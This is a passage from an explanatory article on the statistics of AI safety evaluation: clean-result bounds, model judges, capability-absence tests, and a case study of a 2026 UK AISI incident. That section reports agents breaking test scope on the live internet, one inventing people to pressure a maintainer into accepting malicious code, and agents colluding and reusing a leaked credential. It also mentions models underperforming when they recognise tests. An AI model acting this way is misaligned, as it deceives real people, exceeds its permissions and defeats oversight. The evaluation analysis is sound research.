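An evaluator without earlier models' results can still use the new model's own results on other topics, which helps when a large test has only a few questions on the topic of interest. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) combines the model's average on each topic's questions with a regression's prediction based on the model's accuracy on the other questions. The method, called empirical Bayes, gives more weight to whichever estimate is more reliable for that topic.

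Suppose a model gets 10 of 20 tax-law questions right, a score of 50% with a standard error of 11 points. Its results on other subjects predict 70% for tax law, and such predictions are typically off by 8 points. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared error gives the score about a third of the weight and the prediction two-thirds. The combined estimate is 63%, with a margin of error of about 13 points, compared with 22 for the score alone. If the model had scored 50% on 200 questions, the score would get 84% of the weight, and the combined estimate would be 53%.

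In experiments on several datasets, Fogliato and colleagues found that the combination was consistently more precise than either estimate alone. Its confidence intervals were narrower than those for the direct average, and they contained the true value at close to the stated rate.

The evaluator needs enough topics to learn how far the predictions usually miss. The score for an unusual topic can also be misleading. If the model really is bad at tax law, its results in other subjects pull its tax law score up, and good average coverage across topics doesn't guarantee good coverage for tax law.

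### A model judge and 50 human labels

Suppose a company has 2,000 answers from its chatbot but can pay experts to grade only 50. It can have a language model grade all 2,000, then correct the model's average grade by the average difference between its grades and the experts' grades on those 50. The arithmetic is the same as in the example with 5,000 items, with the model's grades in place of the predictions.

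In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show that no unbiased method of this kind can make the expert labels worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the experts'. They also show that if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the system under test succeeds, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of the labels. At that limit, 50 labels would count as 100, and a margin of error of 14 points would fall to 10.

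The possible gain is smaller still for systems with middling scores. The paper's formulas imply that, under the same condition, a judge can multiply the effective number of expert labels by at most twice the system's success rate. At a success rate of 80%, 50 labels can be worth at most 80, which cuts the margin of error from 11 points to 9 at best. At 50%, the judge cannot reduce the 14-point margin at all. A high agreement rate can also mean little, since a judge that approves every answer agrees with the experts 90% of the time if 90% of the answers are good.

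In tests on MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found gains below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Many gains were far smaller. On chatbot conversations, the gains from using GPT-4 as judge came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it.

The limit of two doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, when there is enough data to train a specialised judge, or when the system under test is much weaker than the judge. Dorner and colleagues' limit also assumes that the 50 labels are the only source of information about the judge's errors, so outside knowledge about the judge may help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), for example, builds the judge's rates of correct and false approvals into the estimate.

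Doubling the value of expensive labels is still worthwhile. A company that pays experts $100 per answer would save up to $5,000 by labeling 50 answers instead of 100, less the cost of running the judge.

### Which small tests can use these methods

tinyBenchmarks' approach works best when a large public benchmark has item-by-item results for many models and the new model resembles them. A developer who checks a model every day during training is in this position. For a model that may be better than all its predecessors, random items with corrected predictions are safer than any specially selected set.

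A team that has just written 50 questions has no results from earlier models to use. It could run a few dozen older models on the questions, but this would cost more than it saved. More importantly, the team has no larger pool of questions on which to predict a score. These methods estimate the score on a pool from a part of it, so they can't reduce the error that comes from the pool itself being a sample. Even if 30 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks perfectly predicted an agent's score on all 89, a score of 80% would still have a margin of error of about 8 points as an estimate for tasks of that kind in general.

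Many companies have a pool of thousands of recorded user sessions. Having experts label a random 50 and using a model judge for the rest would suit them, as would empirical Bayes if the sessions fall into many topics.

### Why items chosen for the average miss severe failures

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied item selection to six safety benchmarks to rank models by safety with fewer prompts. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts in 314 categories of risk, an adaptive test closely reproduced the full benchmark's ranking with 99.9% fewer prompts. Each model was tested on about six prompts, so nearly all the categories went untested for that model.

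When choosing fixed sets of prompts, Spagliardi and colleagues discard those whose results hardly vary between models. With at most 82 models per benchmark, their threshold removes only prompts on which all the models had the same result. This is sensible for ranking, because a prompt that every model handles safely doesn't help show which is safer. But a new model may do something disastrous on a prompt that every earlier model handled safely. The rule would also remove a prompt on which every model failed, which a safety team would want to know about.

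Adaptive tests have the same problem. A prompt that a model has a 99.8% chance of handling safely carries about 1/125 of the information of an equally discriminating prompt with a 50% chance, so the software will almost never choose it. But these prompts matter most when the rare failure is as severe as deleting a database.

Prediction can't make up for the items left out, because it works only if the new model fails in the ways earlier models failed. If no earlier model ever deleted a database, their results would give no sign that the new one might.

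Random selection at least gives every prompt the same chance of being included. If a new model fails severely on 10 prompts out of 5,000, a random 50 have about a one in ten chance of including at least one of them. Nobody can calculate that chance for 50 prompts chosen because earlier models disagreed on them.

Evaluators can also aim a test at severe failures. Ling and colleagues describe adaptive methods that devote more of the test to rare failures, then correct the average using the known probability of selecting each item. Without that correction, the average would greatly overstate how often failures occur in ordinary use.

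## No failures observed: clean results on benchmarks of harmful requests

A benchmark of harmful requests is a list of prompts that a model should refuse, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. A grader reads each response and counts the ones that comply. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited of these benchmarks, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses them all, the result is clean, meaning that the test found no failures.

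The usual margin of error is useless when no failures are observed, because it gives a score of 0% an interval with no width. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out what a clean result establishes. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The paper is a single-author preprint from the research group of a security firm, APIsec, but its mathematics is elementary and its main figures are easy to recompute.

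### The chance of missing a failure

Suppose a model fails on a share p of all the requests that the test represents. It handles any one of them safely with probability 1 − p. If the items are independent, the chance that it handles all n safely is

(1 − p)^n

A model that fails on 1% of requests has a 61% chance (0.99^50) of completing 50 items without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is 95%.

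| True failure rate | Clean result on 20 items | On 30 | On 50 | On 520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 4% | 0.5% | Almost never |
| 5% | 36% | 21% | 8% | Almost never |
| 1% | 82% | 74% | 61% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 59% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 95% |

A test of 50 items will usually expose a model that fails on one request in ten. It can't reliably distinguish a model that fails on one request in 1,000 from one that never fails, because the model that sometimes fails will still get a clean result 95% of the time.

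### The largest failure rate a clean result allows

An evaluator with a clean result can turn the formula round and ask which failure rates would have made that result surprising. Setting (1 − p)^n to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model shows no failures on 50 items, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is 5.8%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would show no failures.

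The bound is about 3/n, which is easy to work out in your head. This approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand recommended this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

| Items, all without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
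|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end, has an upper limit of 7.1% for 50 clean items. Either limit is acceptable if the evaluator states which one they used.

The bound shrinks faster than an ordinary margin of error. Cook points out in *First time seeing a rare event* that it is proportional to 1/n rather than 1/√n, so doubling the number of items halves it. But the bound has to be very low for severe failures. It takes 299 items without a failure to bring it down to 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. A company that plans to use a system 10,000 times and has tested it on 50 items without a failure can't rule out 580 failures.

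Surgeons have read too much into small series of patients with no failures, as developers can with small sets of prompts. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) looked at published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, and the higher bound implies a series of only about 25 patients. They thought it premature or even irresponsible to call an operation the method of choice based on one such study.

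Using this upper bound as an estimate of the failure rate can be misleading, however. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) describe how one author's newborn daughter became the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. If that were the actual rate, the chance that she had the disorder, which affects one child in 250,000, would have been only about 2%. With their best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, her chance was 5%, so using the upper bound would have understated her risk.

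Pessimism also builds up when bounds are combined, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. Suppose a model has no failures on 50 prompts in each of ten equally important categories of harm. The upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8% for each category, so the average of the ten bounds is also 5.8%. But pooling all 500 prompts gives an upper bound below 0.6% for the model's average failure rate.

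### Common harms and rare ones

Kaur compared the sizes of eight safety test suites with these requirements. Seven have at least 299 prompts, so a clean result on any of them would put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. None has the 2,995 prompts needed to put it below 0.1%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have a 73% chance of a clean result on StrongREJECT (313 prompts), 59% on AdvBench, and 12% on SafetyBench, the largest suite (2,100 prompts).

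Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms but too small by three orders of magnitude for rare ones, though the shortfall depends on how rare the harm is. AdvBench would have to be about 6 times larger for harms that occur at a rate of 0.1%, 58 times larger for 0.01%, and 576 times larger for 0.001%.

The audit covers only sample size, since the eight suites don't all measure the same thing. XSTest's 250 safe prompts test whether a model refuses harmless requests. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so a perfect score on it wouldn't show that the model refuses anything. Kaur acknowledges these differences and doesn't present the figures as a ranking of quality.

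A second calculation shows how far a clean result should change someone's mind. It takes two possible failure rates, one half the other, and divides the chance of a clean result at the lower rate by the chance at the higher rate. For rates of 0.5% and 1%, a clean result on AdvBench is 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence against the higher one. For 0.05% and 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3, and for 0.005% and 0.01% it is 1.03, so a clean result is almost no evidence against the higher rate.

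A 50-item test with no failures is about 15 times as likely at a true failure rate of 5% as at 10%, but only about 1.3 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%. A clean result on a small test can therefore be good evidence that a model produces harmful responses less often than one time in ten.

The factor of 14 needs careful interpretation because even a model with a 0.5% failure rate would get a clean result on AdvBench only 7% of the time. The result therefore suggests a failure rate below both of those compared.

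The factor needed depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator starts with even odds between the two rates and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the regulator should want a factor of 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. If developers can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot even double the odds of safety for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. In such cases, Kaur advises developers to stop asking for larger benchmarks and to rely on other kinds of evidence.

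A stricter grader that also counts borderline responses as failures can sometimes help, because a benchmark of the same size then has more failures to detect. If the result is still clean, it covers borderline responses too. A lenient grader makes a clean result weaker. If it catches only 80% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for 50 clean items rises from 5.8% to 7.3%.

Dividing a benchmark into categories also weakens a clean result. AIR-Bench 2024, for example, has only about 18 prompts per category. A model with no failures in one category could still fail on up to 15% of such requests.

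Developers seldom publish enough data to calculate any of this. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found exact counts of both failures and trials for only one measure of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, typically without a confidence interval.

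### When a dangerous capability can be called absent

One successful attempt is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer system, but it's harder to show that a model can't. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat showing absence as a one-sided test. The evaluator picks a success rate that would be unacceptable, runs the trials, and declares the capability absent at that rate if the model succeeds too rarely to be consistent with it.

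For an unacceptable rate of 1%, this takes 299 trials without a success. Even a model with a true success rate of 0.1%, a tenth of that threshold, would fail this test 26% of the time. Allowing one success raises the number of trials to 473, but the same model would then pass 92% of the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose checking the results after every trial instead of fixing the number in advance. The evaluator computes how much more likely the results so far are at an acceptable rate than at the unacceptable one. The test ends when this ratio is high enough to declare the capability absent, or low enough to give up. They report that the method needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability really is absent.

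With an acceptable rate of 0.1%, an unacceptable rate of 1%, and stopping points of 20 and 1/20, each trial without a success multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides it by 10. The test ends after 332 trials if none of them succeeds. For a model whose true rate is 0.1%, it takes roughly 420 trials on average. A fixed-length test with about the same error rates takes 628 trials and allows two successes, so the first test needs about a third fewer trials on average.

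Fifty trials are too few to show that a model lacks a capability, whatever the stopping rule. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 61% chance of no successes in 50 trials, so anyone who then concludes that the capability is absent will be wrong about such a model at least that often. Reducing this error rate to 5% takes at least 299 trials under any rule.

Evaluators usually test for several capabilities, which gives them more chances to clear one wrongly. If ten capabilities are all exactly at the threshold and each is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is 40%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the ten capabilities then needs 528 clean trials instead of 299, and 50 clean trials give an upper bound of 10% instead of 5.8%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to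 published evaluations and found that several widely cited claims that a capability was absent rested on too few trials to support the policy claims made with them.

More trials won't help if the evaluator is asking in the wrong way. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot set an upper limit on a model's capabilities. Better tools, further training or a new way of prompting may let the same model succeed at tasks it used to fail, and evaluators have no principled way to know when they have seen its best performance. So the limit that 299 clean trials set on the model's success rate applies only to the procedure used.

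This objection is right, but it matters less when a model is far from being dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, a weak early language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The paper recommends that developers show a large margin of safety, because later additions to a model could make it more capable. Failure at much easier versions of a dangerous task is better evidence of safety than a narrow failure at the task itself.

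Skilled attackers can also get more evidence from each trial. Suppose a red team succeeds against 90% of models known to be dangerous and 10% of acceptable ones. An unsuccessful attack on a new model is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is dangerous. In Kaur's comparison of failure rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, about 4,400 clean prompts would provide as much evidence. If the team instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, an unsuccessful attack would be only 1.5 times as likely for an acceptable model as for a dangerous one.

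A whole attack counts as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous answer. The calculation also requires the team's success rate against dangerous models, which the team can measure by attacking a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the team's success rate against them.

### Fifty prompts or 250 responses

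A model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. Suppose an evaluator samples five responses to each of 50 prompts and finds no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is 1.2% if all 250 responses are independent, but 5.8% if the five responses to a prompt always have the same outcome.

Most cases usually fall in between. If the prompts' failure rates follow a Beta distribution and two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the bound is about 2.6%. Kaur recommends using this kind of model rather than putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials.

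Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how easily a rate per prompt can be confused with a rate per response. It reported a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2% (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all. Between 4 and 20 of those responses could have been harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. The rate per response matters more to users because they receive responses, but Kaur points out that it cannot be calculated from the card.

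Repeated sampling can reveal failures that a few responses miss. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) gave four models about 225 prompts drawn from AIR-Bench 2024. With three responses per prompt at temperature zero, 82% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure. Broadwater then sampled the same prompts 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Many prompts that had looked safe sometimes failed, and for most prompts the estimated failure rate stabilized only after about 20 to 50 responses. Models with similar scores on the three-response test differed by up to a factor of two in their failure rates under repeated sampling.

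A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three times in a row, but only an 8% chance of passing 50 times in a row. After three clean responses, the 95% upper bound on a prompt's failure rate is 63%.

Broadwater also says that collecting only a few responses per prompt systematically underestimates how often failures occur. That is true for most individual prompts that fail occasionally, but it shouldn't be true for the average over all prompts. If each prompt is tested three times, a prompt that fails at least once shows a failure rate of at least 33%, which offsets the 0% shown by prompts that happen to pass every time. Collecting more responses per prompt mainly helps identify which prompts fail occasionally. The study also counted incoherent answers as failures, so its failure rates include more than harmful output.

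For estimating the overall failure rate, adding a new prompt helps at least as much as sampling another response to an old one, as with the AIME problems. Sampling the same prompt repeatedly makes more sense when users will send nearly the same request many times, or when one failure on that request would be a disaster.

### Test prompts and real use

The upper bound applies to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries.

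This is unsurprising, since most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. Kaur notes that the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks, but that there is no large public collection of real attacks to check them against. Unless there is reason to think the test prompts resemble the requests that matter, a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in use. For example, a model could refuse all 520 prompts in plain English but comply when an attacker translates or encodes them.

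If the test does represent one kind of harmful request, an evaluator can take into account how rare that kind is. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that the model does not refuse by the share of real queries that are of that kind. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm, which made up 0.05% of queries in a collection of real conversations. The estimated exposure is 0.022 × 0.0005, or about 1 in 100,000 queries. It refused 84.8% of prompts for sexual content, which made up 5.9% of queries, so the estimate is about 900 in 100,000. (The published table gives about 120, which doesn't match the formula.)

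The same method makes a small clean result more useful. With no failures on 50 prompts about self-harm, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8% of such requests, or about 3 in 100,000 of all queries. A service with 10 million queries a day could still have up to 290 failures daily. The calculation also depends on the share of self-harm requests being known and fixed, which would be a bad assumption if attackers can send as many as they like.

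A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Kaur cites research showing that language models can deliberately underperform on evaluations. Suppose a model recognises 40 of 50 prompts as tests and always behaves well on those. Only the other ten give evidence about how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and ten clean results are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. If it recognises all the prompts, even 5,000 clean results would show only how it behaves when it recognises a test.

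### Evidence from before the test

Reliability engineers argue that such enormous samples aren't always needed. A test is rarely the only evidence about a system, and if there were already good reasons to think it safe, fewer clean results should be enough.

Winkler and colleagues give a medical example. A contrast agent used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's rate. But suppose that, before seeing these results, doctors expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one on average and were 95% sure that its rate was below 0.75%. Combining this belief with the results from the 167 patients gives a 95% upper limit of 0.11%, about 16 times lower.

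The difference comes from the prior belief, so that belief needs good support. Even priors meant to be neutral lead to different upper limits on the failure rate after a clean result. With 20 clean items, the limit is 13% if all failure rates are considered equally plausible at the start, and 9% with the Jeffreys prior, another common choice.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, developed a way to use prior evidence without assuming more than it supports. Engineers state only how confident they are, before the test, that the system has met a design goal. The method then uses the prior belief that is least favourable to the claim of safety among all those consistent with that statement.

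Let ε be the design goal, θ the prior confidence that the failure rate is at or below it, and p the failure rate the engineers want to rule out. The least favourable belief puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. The number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence is then

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/ln((1 − ε)/(1 − p))

In the United States in 2013, human drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. By the standard calculation, a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues' method reduces the required distance to 69 million miles if engineers are already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, but raises it to 476 million if they are only 10% confident.

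The formula also applies to prompts. Suppose a developer is 90% confident before the test that a model fails on no more than 0.1% of requests, and wants to be 95% confident afterward that it fails on no more than 1%. The developer then needs 83 clean items instead of 299. With prior confidence of 50%, the developer needs 326, and with 10%, 569.

Fifty clean items would raise the first developer's confidence from 90% to 93%. The developer had nearly all of that confidence before the test, so anyone who doubts that prior belief has little reason to accept the conclusion.

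Under this method, if the only prior evidence is about a failure rate of 0.1%, no number of clean trials can support a claim of 0.01%. Zhao and colleagues think the best source of strong prior evidence is a simple safety system that engineers can verify separately, such as one that brings the car to a stop. Giving a coding agent read-only access to the database would be a comparable measure. Engineers can check that restriction by ordinary means, and it works whatever the model tries to do. It doesn't prevent the model from writing harmful text, where safety depends mostly on the model itself.

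Zhao and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out how to justify prior beliefs strong enough to help establish the reliability people want from self-driving cars. Their calculation also assumes that the system doesn't change during the test. A clean record for last month's model can inform the prior belief about this month's model, but the developer still has to explain why retraining wouldn't have introduced a new failure.

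## One severe failure: the UK AI Security Institute's 122 test runs of July 2026

On the morning of 28 July 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, received an alert about unusual data leaving one of their test machines. They found that an agent in a routine evaluation had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and suggest changes to. Within about an hour, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

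The evaluation compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must hack to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models made 122 runs between them. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally stop a released model from helping with hacking.

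After the alert, the staff reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading. In 10 of them, agents had taken a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. In the most serious run, the agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve its code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this run the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

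AISI notified GitHub, the site that hosts the project, helped remove what the agents had left there, and contacted the other people affected. It planned an outside review by METR, tightened its controls on internet access, and began introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run. In October, AISI published an update on its security changes and an investigation into why the model behaved as it did.

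### How often did it happen?

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14% for the true rate. Only one run contained the attempt on the open-source project, which gives a 95% interval of 0.02% to 4.5% by the exact Clopper-Pearson method. Wilson's lower limit is too high when there is a single failure. For one failure in 50 runs, it is 0.35%, but a system with that true rate would fail at least once in 16% of 50-run tests. At the lower limit of a 95% interval, that share should be no more than 2.5%.

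The 8.2% is an average over seven models, so it doesn't give the rate for any one model. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 95% interval (Clopper-Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.07% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |

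These intervals are still too narrow, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. OpenAI (2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol agent reused an access credential that another laboratory's agent had left in public. AISI warns that the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity and were not separate incidents.

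AISI also looked closely at these 122 runs because one of them had set off an alarm. An evaluation singled out for that reason will usually have a higher failure rate than the institute's evaluations in general, just as the best of ten prompts usually has a score that is too high. Searching the runs that set off no alarm corrects for this, and AISI is now auditing its past evaluations. Anthropic ran a similar search after four earlier incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts picked out by a first scan, and the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

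### Why one failure can be enough

Some decisions don't require a precise estimate of the rate. One confirmed case refutes the claim that a system never does something, whether the test had 50 runs or 50,000.

AISI had relied on an assumption of this kind, and a single run was enough to show that it was wrong. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. It had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as the models improved.

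A week before the incident, the institute had published the share of runs in which models attempted an out-of-scope or prohibited action on its cyber evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the figures as 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. So another 10 runs with breaches out of 122 would not have been surprising in themselves. The surprise was how far one agent went, which a rate that counts all breaches equally doesn't measure.

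One failure can also be enough to make a decision when the system will be used many times. One failure on 50 items gives a 95% interval of 0.05% to 10.6% for the failure rate. The table shows how many failures each end of that interval implies if the test represents actual use.

| Planned uses | Failures at the lower limit | Failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 106 |
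| 10,000 | 5 | 1,065 |
| 1,000,000 | 506 | 106,000 |

A company that expects a million uses and can't accept 500 deleted databases doesn't need a better estimate, because even the lowest rate in the interval is too high. For a company that expects 1,000 uses, the interval runs from probably no deleted databases to about a hundred, so it needs a better estimate.

These numbers shrink if the test consists of unusually hard cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates on its benchmarks of challenging conversations don't represent average use, because OpenAI built the benchmarks around cases that its models were handling badly. If only 1% of real uses resemble the test items and the rest are safe, the lower limit for a million uses falls from about 500 failures to about five.

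Unlike a clean result, a failure also leaves a record that people can study. AISI's staff could see that open internet access had made the actions possible, that nobody was watching the runs live, and that a mistake in some of the prompts had made the task look impossible to solve legitimately. They could fix these problems without knowing whether the true rate of the worst behaviour was 0.02% or 4.5%.

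The average score would have hidden the problem. If a judge gives 49 answers a 9 and one disastrous answer a 0, the average is 8.82. A system with 41 answers marked 9 and nine marked 8 has the same average and no disaster. The t interval for the first system, ±0.36, includes 9.0, so this test can't distinguish it from a system that scores 9 on every answer.

### False alarms

All of this depends on the failure being real. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of good answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 good answers is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. With 30 good answers it is 45%, and with 20 it is 33%. To keep the chance below 5% with 50 good answers, the grader must wrongly flag no more than about one good answer in 1,000.

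Most of a grader's flags will be false if the failure is rare. If a system fails severely on one answer in 1,000, and the grader catches every real failure but also flags 2% of the good answers, then among 1,000 answers it will flag the one failure and about 20 good ones. A flagged answer therefore has only about a 5% chance of being a real failure.

OpenAI has had a similar experience with its own monitor, a language model that rates the severity of each piece of misconduct from 0 to 4. A 4 means the action seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI says the monitor has only ever assigned a 4 by mistake or in artificial cases made to test it. A rule that blocked a model after any severity-4 flag would so far have blocked only models that had done nothing of that severity.

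A person can catch false flags by reading the flagged answers. On a 50-item test this grader produces about one false flag on average, so the checking takes little time. If a second reviewer independently makes the same mistake on 2% of good answers, the chance that at least one false flag remains falls from 64% to 2%. But if the grader and the reviewer misunderstand the rules in the same way, their errors aren't independent, and the second review will miss the false flags that result.

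Kaur expresses how much this matters in terms of ε, the probability that the procedure would produce the finding falsely. A reproduced failure is 1/ε times as likely for a model that is capable of the harmful output as for one that isn't. For an unchecked flag from the grader above, ε is 64%, so the ratio is at most 1.6. If ε is 2%, the ratio can be as high as 50.

Running the failed item again can help too. If the system fails on that item 30% of the time, ten more runs have a 97% chance of including at least one more failure. If it fails 1% of the time, ten more runs have about a 90% chance of including none. So a failure that doesn't recur may still have been real, especially if it left physical evidence, such as a database the agent deleted.

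### The system or the set-up

Some observers thought AISI's test setup explained the incident. In *Incident Report*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2026) finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets.

The details partly support him. OpenAI says the prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they couldn't, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, the mistaken prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

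It is also unclear, according to the part of AISI's technical report that Willison quotes, whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. A diagram he reproduces from the report shows that the agent apparently chose the project because it mistakenly believed the project was connected with the task. Mistaking the maintainer for part of an exercise is a different error from knowingly deceiving a person and would need a different fix, although the maintainer received the malicious code either way.

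So the failure is evidence about the system under the conditions of the test. A customer who uses Mythos 5 with the normal filters can't conclude much from it about their own risk, and AISI says it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. But AISI describes the test conditions as common practice in evaluations of advanced models, so the incident is direct evidence about the risk to people who work with models under similar conditions.

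An evaluator can next correct the prompt, state the rule about the internet, or turn the filters back on, and measure how much the failure rate falls. Changing only one of these conditions at a time shows the effect of each.

### One failure can point to the lower rate

People tend to treat a severe failure as a sign that the system fails often. Whether it is depends on which rates they had in mind before the test. Kaur makes the same comparison of two rates for a single failure as for a clean result. If the higher rate is p, the lower rate is half of it, and exactly one of n items fails, the chance of that result at the higher rate divided by its chance at the lower rate is

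2 × ((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))^(n − 1)

The 2 appears because the one item that failed was twice as likely to fail at the higher rate. The rest of the formula accounts for the n − 1 items that did not fail, each of which slightly favours the lower rate. The table applies the formula to 50 items and, for comparison, shows the effect of a result with no failures.

| Rates compared | No failures on 50 items | One failure on 50 items |
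|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 15 times as likely at 5% | 7 times as likely at 5% |
| 5% and 2.5% | 3.7 times as likely at 2.5% | 1.8 times as likely at 2.5% |
| 2.8% and 1.4% | 2.0 times as likely at 1.4% | Equally likely |
| 1% and 0.5% | 1.3 times as likely at 0.5% | 1.6 times as likely at 1% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.03 times as likely at 0.05% | 1.95 times as likely at 0.1% |

An evaluator running 50 items should expect an average of 1.4 failures if the failure rate is 2.8%, and 0.7 if it is 1.4%. The chance of exactly one failure is about 35% at either rate, so seeing one doesn't help the evaluator choose between them. If the evaluator had feared a rate of 10%, which would produce five failures on average, a single failure suggests that the rate is lower.

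When the rates are very low, a failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, but its effect never exceeds a factor of two in this comparison. By Kaur's formula for the crossing point, a failure on a 50-item test is more informative than a clean result when the higher rate is below about 1.4%. On a 520-prompt benchmark, the crossing point is 0.13%.

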